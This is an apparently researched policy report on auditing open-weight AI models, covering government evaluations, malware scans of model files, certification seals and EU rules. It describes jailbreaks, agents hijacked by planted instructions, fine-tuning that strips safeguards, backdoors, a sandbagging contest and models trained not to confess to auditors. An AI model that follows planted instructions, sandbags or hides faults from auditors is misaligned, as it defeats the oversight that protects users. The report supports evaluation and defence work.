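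Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and notes that Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This right is useful because it lets readers know that a report may omit something, even if they don't know what.

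Goodfire's part is most relevant to internal tools, because its researchers will examine the internals of a leading closed model during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If the tools work well, the detailed evidence may stay inside the company, and people who want to build shared tools for open-weight models would learn little from it.

The assessors accept these conditions because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Publishing the weights later doesn't address those risks. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't approve the auditor's staff, withhold the model or edit the report.

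### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has used that freedom more than most. It began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025 and later tested models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It shared the work on Kimi K3 with UK AISI, which later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the results as *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

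| Models | Published results | Time since release | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months for R1, 6 weeks for V3.1 | Abilities, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 5 weeks | Abilities, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About 1 week | Abilities, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 3 to 5 weeks | Abilities, hijacking, refusals |
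| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | 1 week, and 4 days before the weights were due | Hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 December 2026 | About 5 weeks after the weights | Hacking |

The delay for GLM-5.2 is uncertain because CAISI's report is dated 8 July on its cover but quotes a stock market value from 17 July. Either way, results now come much faster than they did for DeepSeek R1, which matters because nobody can recall weights after their release. Kimi K3 is the only case where the results came out before the weights were due, so Moonshot could in principle still have withheld the weights. But testing that early meant UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of hacking tests, because of how Moonshot was hosting the model at the time.

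CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro best shows what an independent tester can add. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that DeepSeek publicly made the more modest claim that V4 was three to six months behind the leaders. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. The model scored 97% on a well-known mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private programming test that CAISI had built. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it can't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards.

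To get a single figure, CAISI uses a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method assumes a single kind of ability explains performance on every task, which makes models easy to rank but hides their particular strengths.

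Outsiders can't repeat private tests, and even a public test can give different results when different groups run it. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits, while the joint report on Kimi K3 later that month gave the same model 24%. The gap is small and may come from a change in settings, but it would matter if a regulator had set a threshold at 22%. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests to rule out errors in its own set-up, and it warned that the model might behave differently when people use it through Z.ai's service instead of running the weights themselves. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

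Some outside audits have found the kinds of fault that a shared auditing tool would look for. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of this, and testing in Chinese needs no access to the model's internals. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used a common jailbreak and found that the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

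None of these evaluations reports reading activations or searching for backdoors. A clean result from a government tester is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalties or triggers, and CAISI doesn't claim otherwise. Just Security, a law and policy publication, carried a proposal for American testing standards that lists the presence of backdoors as "measurable", alongside jailbreaks and hijacking. That is too optimistic, because scanners have been tested on only a few kinds of backdoor.

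The results have affected governments more than the models. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI uses this gap to anticipate when an ability will become available without the safeguards that closed developers can apply. In its latest test, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. If UK AISI tested the released version, the model has considerable hacking skill despite Moonshot's removal of hacking data.

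In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, can issue guidelines but can't make them binding, as Just Security explains. NIST also lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, so CAISI's results could have some effect on sales. There is no sign that a developer has withdrawn or changed a released model because of those results. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, a marked improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025, but it comes from a different company and its resistance may have other causes.

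CAISI takes no money from the developers it tests and gives them no say over what it publishes, but it is subject to political direction. NIST announced the first DeepSeek results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also said in the announcement that the evaluation responded to a presidential plan directing CAISI to study Chinese models. The measurements may well be accurate, but a buyer in Brazil or India has reason to want the same tests run by someone with no stake in American AI. Because the models' weights are public, someone else could run at least the tests that are public.

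### The scan that already runs on every model

One check, a scan for malicious code, covers nearly every public model on Hugging Face because the site runs it automatically on uploaded files. Many model files use a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object in the programming language Python. One of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer that loads the file. An attacker can add code that opens a connection to their own machine as soon as someone loads the model. A scanner reads the instructions without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions.

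Security scans have covered far more models than any behavioural audit. The security company Protect AI reported in *4M Models Scanned* (2025), a joint post with Hugging Face, that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories in about six months. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories. Hugging Face also looks up files in VirusTotal, a database of known malware, but this lookup works only if someone has already submitted the same file.

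Very few of the flagged models are likely to be attacks. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Jian Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined more than 705,000 models on such sites and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. At that rate, Protect AI's 1.41 million repositories would contain around 180. Even if the scanner caught them all, more than 99% of the flagged models would be harmless. The false positive rate is still not quite 3.7%, because a "suspicious" file may really contain a risky function that its author used innocently. JFrog, another security company, announced in *JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models* (2025) that its closer analysis of the code removed over 96% of the false alarms from the scanners then in use and found 25 malicious models they had missed.

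Attackers have found ways round the scanners too. In *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (2025), the security company ReversingLabs described two models whose files were deliberately broken after the malicious instructions. Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so the attack ran before the error stopped the loading. Hugging Face's scanner failed on the broken files and did not flag them. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing about them, and the scanner's makers fixed the flaw.

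Such a scan can't reveal how a model behaves because it doesn't examine what the weights do. In the toy model, changing one weight from −1 to 0 altered the activations for every token that used it. A malware scanner would treat both versions as harmless lists of numbers. A safer file format called safetensors stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, which leaves no room for executable code, but it can still store a model with a backdoor. A "safe" label next to a model's files means that loading them probably won't run malicious code on the user's computer.

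File scanning is the best working example of a universal check. The platform runs the scan without having to ask the developer, and users see the result before downloading. The scan works on any model stored as a pickle file because all pickle files follow the same rules, whereas activations have no common format across models.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Making audits compulsory does not ensure that people carry them out or publish them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

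The auditor must calculate the share of each group that the tool selects, then divide each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit requirement, although it could face a claim under other discrimination laws.

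For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so at most 5% of the employers had posted an audit that a determined applicant could find. The law applies only to tools that replace or "substantially assist" a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

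*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of people who worked under the law, found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The employer or the software vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor.

Two years after enforcement began, the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software went to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know the employer uses it.

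Open-weight models avoid one of these problems, because an auditor doesn't have to ask an employer for the software. But whoever deploys the model still decides what data to give it and how to act on its scores, and those choices affect who gets an interview. A law requiring audits of every open-weight model used in hiring would run into the same difficulty of finding out who uses them.

### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

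The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants over two years:

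1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
3. Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

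The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is stronger evidence than any AI audit can offer so far, because the comparison group shows what would have happened without the reform. We can't tell from the trial which change had the largest effect, because the treated plants got all of them together.

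### What carries over to AI

Re-checking should work better for open-weight models than it did in Gujarat. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor whose reading looks wrong can blame the weather or the production schedule. A model file stays the same, so a second team can load identical weights, run the same tests and expect nearly the same results. Re-checks also don't have to be frequent. If a dishonest auditor falsifies 20 reports and someone re-checks a random 5% of all reports, the chance of examining at least one false report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Re-checking 20% raises it to about 99%.

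Who chooses the auditor matters less when anyone can download the model and publish a critical report. It matters more when a company wants a certificate to show its customers. If the company can hire any auditor and withhold bad results, it can try several until one passes the model. Assigning auditors at random would help prevent this, but it requires enough competent auditors to choose from. At present, a few organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do much of the in-depth work at the leading AI companies, and a random draw from three or four candidates would make little difference.

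METR and Transluce refused direct payment from the companies, at least for the assessments described here, but companies can still reward or punish an evaluator by granting or withholding access. A central fund to pay auditors can't fix this on its own, because the companies would still control access. Developers of open-weight models can't take away access to the weights, but it is unclear who would pay for auditing them. CAISI and UK AISI spend public money on a handful of prominent models, and derivatives get almost no auditing beyond the malware scan.

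AI auditing does not yet have other conditions that existed in Gujarat. The law there set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and trained staff with the right equipment could measure it reliably. The auditors had mostly been reporting false numbers because it was profitable, and better incentives fixed that. Honest auditors looking for a concealed ability or a backdoor can still be wrong. The blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest had every reason to get the answer right, but it classified only two of five models correctly, even after retraining them. Rechecking the team's work with the same methods might have repeated its mistakes. Rewarding auditors for accuracy has a similar weakness, because someone needs to know the right answer, and nobody does when a real model has an unknown fault. Regulators could get round this by slipping test models, some with planted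 behaviours and some clean, into an auditor's normal workload and scoring the results.

The Gujarat regulator could also order a plant to close or cut off its water and electricity, which gave owners a reason to care about the reports' findings. A government has much less power over a foreign developer that gives its weights away.

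## How a passed audit can mislead

Better incentives can make auditors more honest, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from an honest report. Suppose a scanner correctly reports no sign of a backdoor in a model, and a hospital then uses a compressed copy to write to patients without testing the copy. The hospital has false assurance, which means it has more confidence in the model than the audit justifies.

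### A pass on one fault

In the early 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known body certifying websites' privacy practices. Its rules required a site to disclose what data it collected and to accept complaints, but they didn't limit how much email it sent or what software it offered. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes a certified site, Maxmoolah.com, that promised "free" gifts. Giving it a single email address led to 485 different emails a week. The site could have followed every TRUSTe rule and still been a site most visitors would want to avoid. Edelman thinks users took such seals as a general sign of good business practices.

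A model that passes a backdoor scan could still be biased against some loan applicants, because the scan doesn't test for that. An audit of a company's procedures has a similar gap, since a well-run company can release a faulty model. The expert group in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* wants certificates to cover the product as well as the company's system for managing AI. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that for high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the company's development process or management system.

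The wording of a certificate can also imply more than the audit tested. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged specific scenarios, but it made them see the AI as more benevolent. A backdoor scan provides no evidence of benevolence, so an auditor has good reason to avoid calling a model "trustworthy".

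### The audited file and the system in use

People often run a different version of a model from the one an auditor tested, such as a compressed version with rounded weights. In the toy model from the start, rounding the weight 0.5 up to 1 changes the activations for "river" from (1, 3) to (1, 4) but leaves "loan" at (0, 6). An auditor who compared the two versions only on "loan" would conclude that compression had changed nothing. A real model has billions of weights, and nobody can compare the two versions on every input.

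Fine-tuning can change a model much more. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Even with its safeguards in place, Llama-3.3-70B complied much more often than the other Llama models.

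Removing the safeguards barely changed what the models knew. On multiple-choice questions about related biology, the smallest Llama model got about 55% right and the largest about 85%, with or without safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two measures to estimate a model's usable dangerous ability:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests it complies with × share of knowledge questions it gets right

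At 5% compliance, the smallest Llama model would score about 0.03 and the largest about 0.04. At 95%, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. An audit of the intact models would therefore make them look almost equally safe, although the largest is considerably more dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. The score is a rough proxy, because the knowledge questions are harmless and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. Still, compliance rises so much that testing only the released file is a poor guide to what a malicious user could get from the model.

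A model's safeguards can also weaken by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. If a company fine-tunes an audited model on its own customer records, the model could therefore stop refusing some requests that it refused during the audit.

Someone who uses a model through an app usually can't check which file is running or what instructions the provider has added. In *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, projectvail describes cryptographic proofs that an answer came from the model the provider named. These could help, but Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification methods rest on simplifying assumptions that dishonest developers can exploit. For example, a proof that the right weights produced an answer might not cover a hidden instruction in the prompt.

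### Who asks for a certificate

When certification is voluntary, the people with the most to hide may be the most eager to get it. Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites. He assessed how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for emails, installed downloads and looked for scams.

| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
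|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal given trustworthy) > P(seal given untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the first figure was 0.17% and the second 0.38%, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less because of the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but there were only three failures, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

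TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion in response to an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, they don't contradict Edelman, because a certifier can turn away some bad applicants and still approve a group that is worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as the volume of email. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the seal was a poor guide to a site's general conduct than that it failed as a privacy check. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

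The problem seems to have grown gradually. Using old membership lists, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998, but 3.4% among its 1,554 members in January 2006. He had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when he tested them. He suggests that the good reputation of early members made the seal valuable to worse sites that joined later, because users were slow to notice the change. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had not required any site to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

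BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully, but it had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. Auditors of open-weight models would face the same trade-off between strictness and scale. A platform could avoid this by testing every upload, as Hugging Face does for malicious code, so that nobody has to apply. This works for automatic scans that need few resources. An in-depth audit that uploaders have to request would still appeal most to those who needed to overcome suspicion, and a lenient audit would let them do so.

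Voluntary certificates can also be unfair to honest developers who don't have one. In one of three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), seeing a labelled AI system made people trust an unlabelled one less. Most of the 3 million models on Hugging Face would be unlabelled under any in-depth scheme, usually just because nobody had examined them.

### When an audit replaces other checks

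A certificate can do harm even if the audit behind it is fairly good. Suppose a bank's own tests would catch 60% of faulty models, and an outside audit catches 50%. If the two miss faults independently, together they catch 80%. But if the bank cancels its own tests because of the certificate, it catches only 50%, less than the 60% it would have caught without the audit.

There is little direct evidence on how often people do this. The closest is an experiment, summarized by the consultancy OwnYourAI in *Certified But Imperfect*, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, people who had been told it was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). These differences faded once they had used it and seen how reliable it was. The certificate also helped people make better use of an unreliable system,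 because they followed its correct advice more often. These results are mildly reassuring about faults that show up in ordinary use, but using a system would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appeared.

Studies of whether labels affect trust at all disagree:

| Study | What people saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues | Certification labels on AI systems, in three experiments | Higher trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the label listed principles |
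| Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* | Traffic-light ratings on imaginary fridges and voice assistants | Trust rose with the rating; unlabelled products came out as middling |
| Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?* | Trust seals on an AI system | None in general, but higher trust among people who trusted the issuer |
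| Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* | An imaginary investment adviser with a certificate, a mathematical proof or neither | Almost none |

The differences may come partly from the products and the issuers. Most of these studies also asked about imaginary products, and people might act differently with their own money or patients. In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, news of an investment's success or failure mattered much more than how the adviser had been checked. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people wanted mathematical verification most but understood it least, which suggests that a technical-sounding audit could impress people who don't know what it covers.

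None of these experiments tested professional buyers of open-weight models or recorded whether an organisation cancelled its own checks. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a certificate leads buyers to run fewer tests. They could give two groups of buyers the same model, show an audit certificate to only one group, and count the tests each group runs before using the model.

### Open tools and held-back tests

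If an auditing tool is public, a developer can train a model to pass its tests. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their tests secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good.

Secret tests can be useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a public mathematics test but not on CAISI's private programming test, though the tests covered different subjects, so training on public questions may not explain the gap. Openness is useful too. Edelman could measure the failures of TRUSTe's seal only because TRUSTe published its list of members, and when violations were uncovered, the proof came from outside complaints. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight risk needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

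Publishing the tool but keeping some test cases private would preserve much of both benefits. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly released their toolkit's code and its dangerous questions but withheld the answers, though they did so because they considered the answers hazardous. They suggest that other researchers could use the toolkit with private datasets. An auditor could also publish a fingerprint of the private cases (a short code calculated from a file's contents) before the audit, then release the cases after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that the auditor hadn't changed the test to suit the result.

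Open weights make it easier to keep audit questions secret from the developer. An auditor can run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the developer never sees the questions, whereas questions to a closed model normally pass through the company's servers. This doesn't protect a public scanner, because the developer already has it. An auditor could keep a second detection method private, but then nobody else could measure its false positive rate. The auditor could reasonably use such a method to decide which models to investigate, and then publish only findings that others can reproduce.

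Auditors who test models on request should disclose how many versions the developer submitted. If a test misses 12% of faulty models at random, a developer who submits ten faulty versions has about a 72% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.88¹⁰).

### What an audit statement could say

Suppose an uploader writes "this model passed a safety audit" on the page of a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and the audit consisted of one run of Microsoft's backdoor scanner. An imaginary auditor could support this statement instead:

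> On 5 December 2026, Example Audits scanned one file, a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B (fingerprint 9c41…e07b), for backdoors, and the scanner did not flag it. In its developers' tests, the scanner caught 10 of 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that made the model repeat a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Example Audits did not test for hidden loyalties, bias, censorship, dangerous abilities or backdoors triggered by a topic, and did not test the model with its safeguards removed. The result does not cover compressed, merged or retrained copies, or apps that use the model. The uploader submitted one version. This statement expires on 5 June 2027.

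The fingerprint ties the result to an exact file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so anyone who downloads the model can check that they have the version the auditor scanned. A customer of an app can't check this without the provider's help. An audit statement for a whole app would also have to identify its instructions, filters and software.

The detection rate should be for the kind of model and fault in question, so that readers can work out how much a pass lowers the odds of a fault. Ten detections in 12 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 52% to 98%. For other audits, the statement should say whether the test models had been trained to hide their behaviour, because the auditing agents in AuditBench did worse on models trained not to confess.

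An expiry date on an audit is useful even though the model file never changes, because researchers will discover new kinds of fault and better ways to find old ones. A scan from 2026 may look weak by 2028. The list of untested faults can include only faults that someone has already thought of.

Auditors also need a reason to write such statements. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, and it told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence in their worst mistakes, or at least having regulators make them publish complaints. Liability would raise the price of audits and could discourage volunteers from releasing free tools. It would make most sense for organisations that sell certificates, and for claims they could have checked. An auditor who never ran a scan has been negligent, but one who reported a detection rate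 of 83% and missed a backdoor hasn't necessarily been.

Few people will read a paragraph like the one above before downloading a model. A label could shorten it to "No fixed-phrase backdoor found in this file, December 2026. Not tested for other faults." Pfeuffer's graded ratings would be quicker still to read and would distinguish a poor result from a missing one. But a single grade for overall trustworthiness would encourage people to treat a pass on one fault as a pass on all, so a separate grade for each fault would be better.

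Even clear warnings may not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects slightly reduced people's trust in the system, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but barely changed how much its advice swayed them. A platform that wanted to prevent a risky use of a model might therefore have to do more than describe the risk. For example, it could make users confirm which tests they had run themselves before it showed the model as approved for that use.

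## What regulators, researchers and users could do with such tools

A scanner that raises eleven false alarms for every backdoor it finds is a poor basis for banning a model, but it could save a researcher months of searching. How much error people can accept depends on what they do with a flag. Let c₁ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and c₂ the cost of ignoring a true one. If p is the chance that a flagged model really has the fault, acting on the flag is cheaper on average when:

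p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose that checking a flag costs $100 of a researcher's time and that finding a real backdoor is worth $10,000. (The dollar amounts here and below are invented.) Checking is then worthwhile if p is above about 1%. The scanner above has a p of about 8%, so its flags are worth checking. Now suppose a government would do $500 million of harm by banning a clean model and prevent $500 million of harm by banning a faulty one. A ban would be worthwhile only if p were above 50%, far higher than the scanner's 8%.

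### Five roles, from most to least tolerant of error

| Role | Who would use the tool | What follows a flag | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding leads | Researchers | An experiment to test the lead | The researcher, in wasted time |
| Choosing which models to examine | Model-sharing sites, government testers | A closer look by a person | The tester, or users of a faulty model that the tool missed |
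| Corroborating other evidence | Regulators, courts, journalists | A stronger case against the model | The developer, if the case is wrong |
| Informing purchases | Companies, public bodies | More tests, or a different model | The buyer, and a developer who loses a sale |
| Allowing or banning a release | A regulator with legal powers | A delay or a ban | Everyone who would have used a clean model, or the people a faulty one harms |

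Verbalizers are already good enough to find leads. When one's output suggested that Claude had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian, Anthropic's researchers could check the training data. If they had found nothing, they would have lost only some time.

Using a scanner to choose which models to examine takes more staff. Suppose Hugging Face scanned the 44,000 or so models that account for nearly all its downloads, and 44 of them had backdoors. With a detection rate of 87.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the scanner would flag about 39 of the 44, along with 440 clean models. Examining the flagged models at a day each would take one person about two years, which a large platform could afford. The five missed models are a bigger worry, because nobody would look at them again. A spot check of 100 unflagged models would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the five. Adding test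 models with known backdoors to the scanning queue would give a much better estimate of the miss rate.

When an investigator already has other evidence, a flag from this scanner multiplies the odds of a fault by about 88, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. This holds only if the other evidence is independent of the scanner. If an investigator suspects a fault because of a verbalizer's output and then gets a positive result from a probe on the same layer, the same harmless quirk may have caused both results.

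A buyer can act on weaker evidence than a regulator. If switching to another model costs a bank $50,000 and a backdoor would cost it $2 million, the bank should switch when the chance of a backdoor is above 2.5%. A flag that indicates an 8% chance is therefore enough, even though about eleven in twelve developers rejected on this basis would have done nothing wrong. Public buyers should let developers contest a flag, because a rule for every government agency could shut a developer out of a whole market, while one bank's decision loses it a single sale.

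Release decisions require the most accuracy, because wrongly approving a model can do as much harm as wrongly banning one. No internal tool is accurate enough to be the sole basis for such a decision, but a flag could still justify a short delay while people investigate. If a month's delay costs $20 million and releasing a faulty model costs $500 million, the delay is worthwhile when the probability that the flagged model is faulty is above about 4%.

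### Before and after the weights are public

A delay helps only before the developer publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues reported that gpt-oss-120b was getting over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. UK AISI's test result for Kimi K3.1 Pro came five weeks after release. At gpt-oss-120b's rate, a model would be downloaded about 3.5 million times before such a result came out.

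Authorities and platforms still have some options at that point. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful version obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. A replacement should work fairly well for people who want a good model, but not for someone who wants the harmful one. Delisting a model misses renamed derivatives unless the site can trace their origin. Tracing methods exist, and the institute thinks the main barrier is getting platforms to adopt them, though people can evade them with some effort.

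A public warning is easy to issue and withdraw, so it suits a fault that auditors have only partly confirmed. Procurement rules can keep a model out of government offices and perhaps out of government contractors' products. Duties on those who deploy a model apply to organizations such as hospitals and banks, which a regulator can identify and fine. None of these measures stops someone who runs the model privately to write malware.

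Governments have more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic could apply such a restriction on its own servers, but Moonshot could not restrict copies of Kimi that people already have.

Early inspection also allows better repairs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. People can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with a few dozen examples. So if an audit finds a dangerous skill in a finished model, the most durable fix may be to retrain it, which few developers would do voluntarily. Filtering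 doesn't always work, though. Casper and colleagues cite one filter that used less than 1% of the training compute but threw out many harmless documents, and another that didn't work when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

Staged release is a compromise in which a developer first offers the model through its own servers, then gives the weights to approved testers, and publishes them only after the tests. The testers should also examine a retrained copy with its safeguards removed. The early government tests of Kimi K3 followed part of this process, but Moonshot was not required to wait for the results.

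### European Union

The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists duties to give authorities information on request, document the model for companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source providers need not draw up technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. A company's own licence may not qualify if it adds restrictions. The duties on copyright and the training summary still apply.

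The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach that threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

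A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searched and found nobody suitable. No large Chinese developer was among the first companies to sign.

The Commission can also arrange its own tests. *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to evaluate a model if a provider's information isn't enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. It came into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The Commission can demand access to the weights, permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs,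 and any access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. The Future of Life Institute (2026) told the Commission in April that this kind of access greatly affects how rigorous an evaluation is and how far people can trust its findings.

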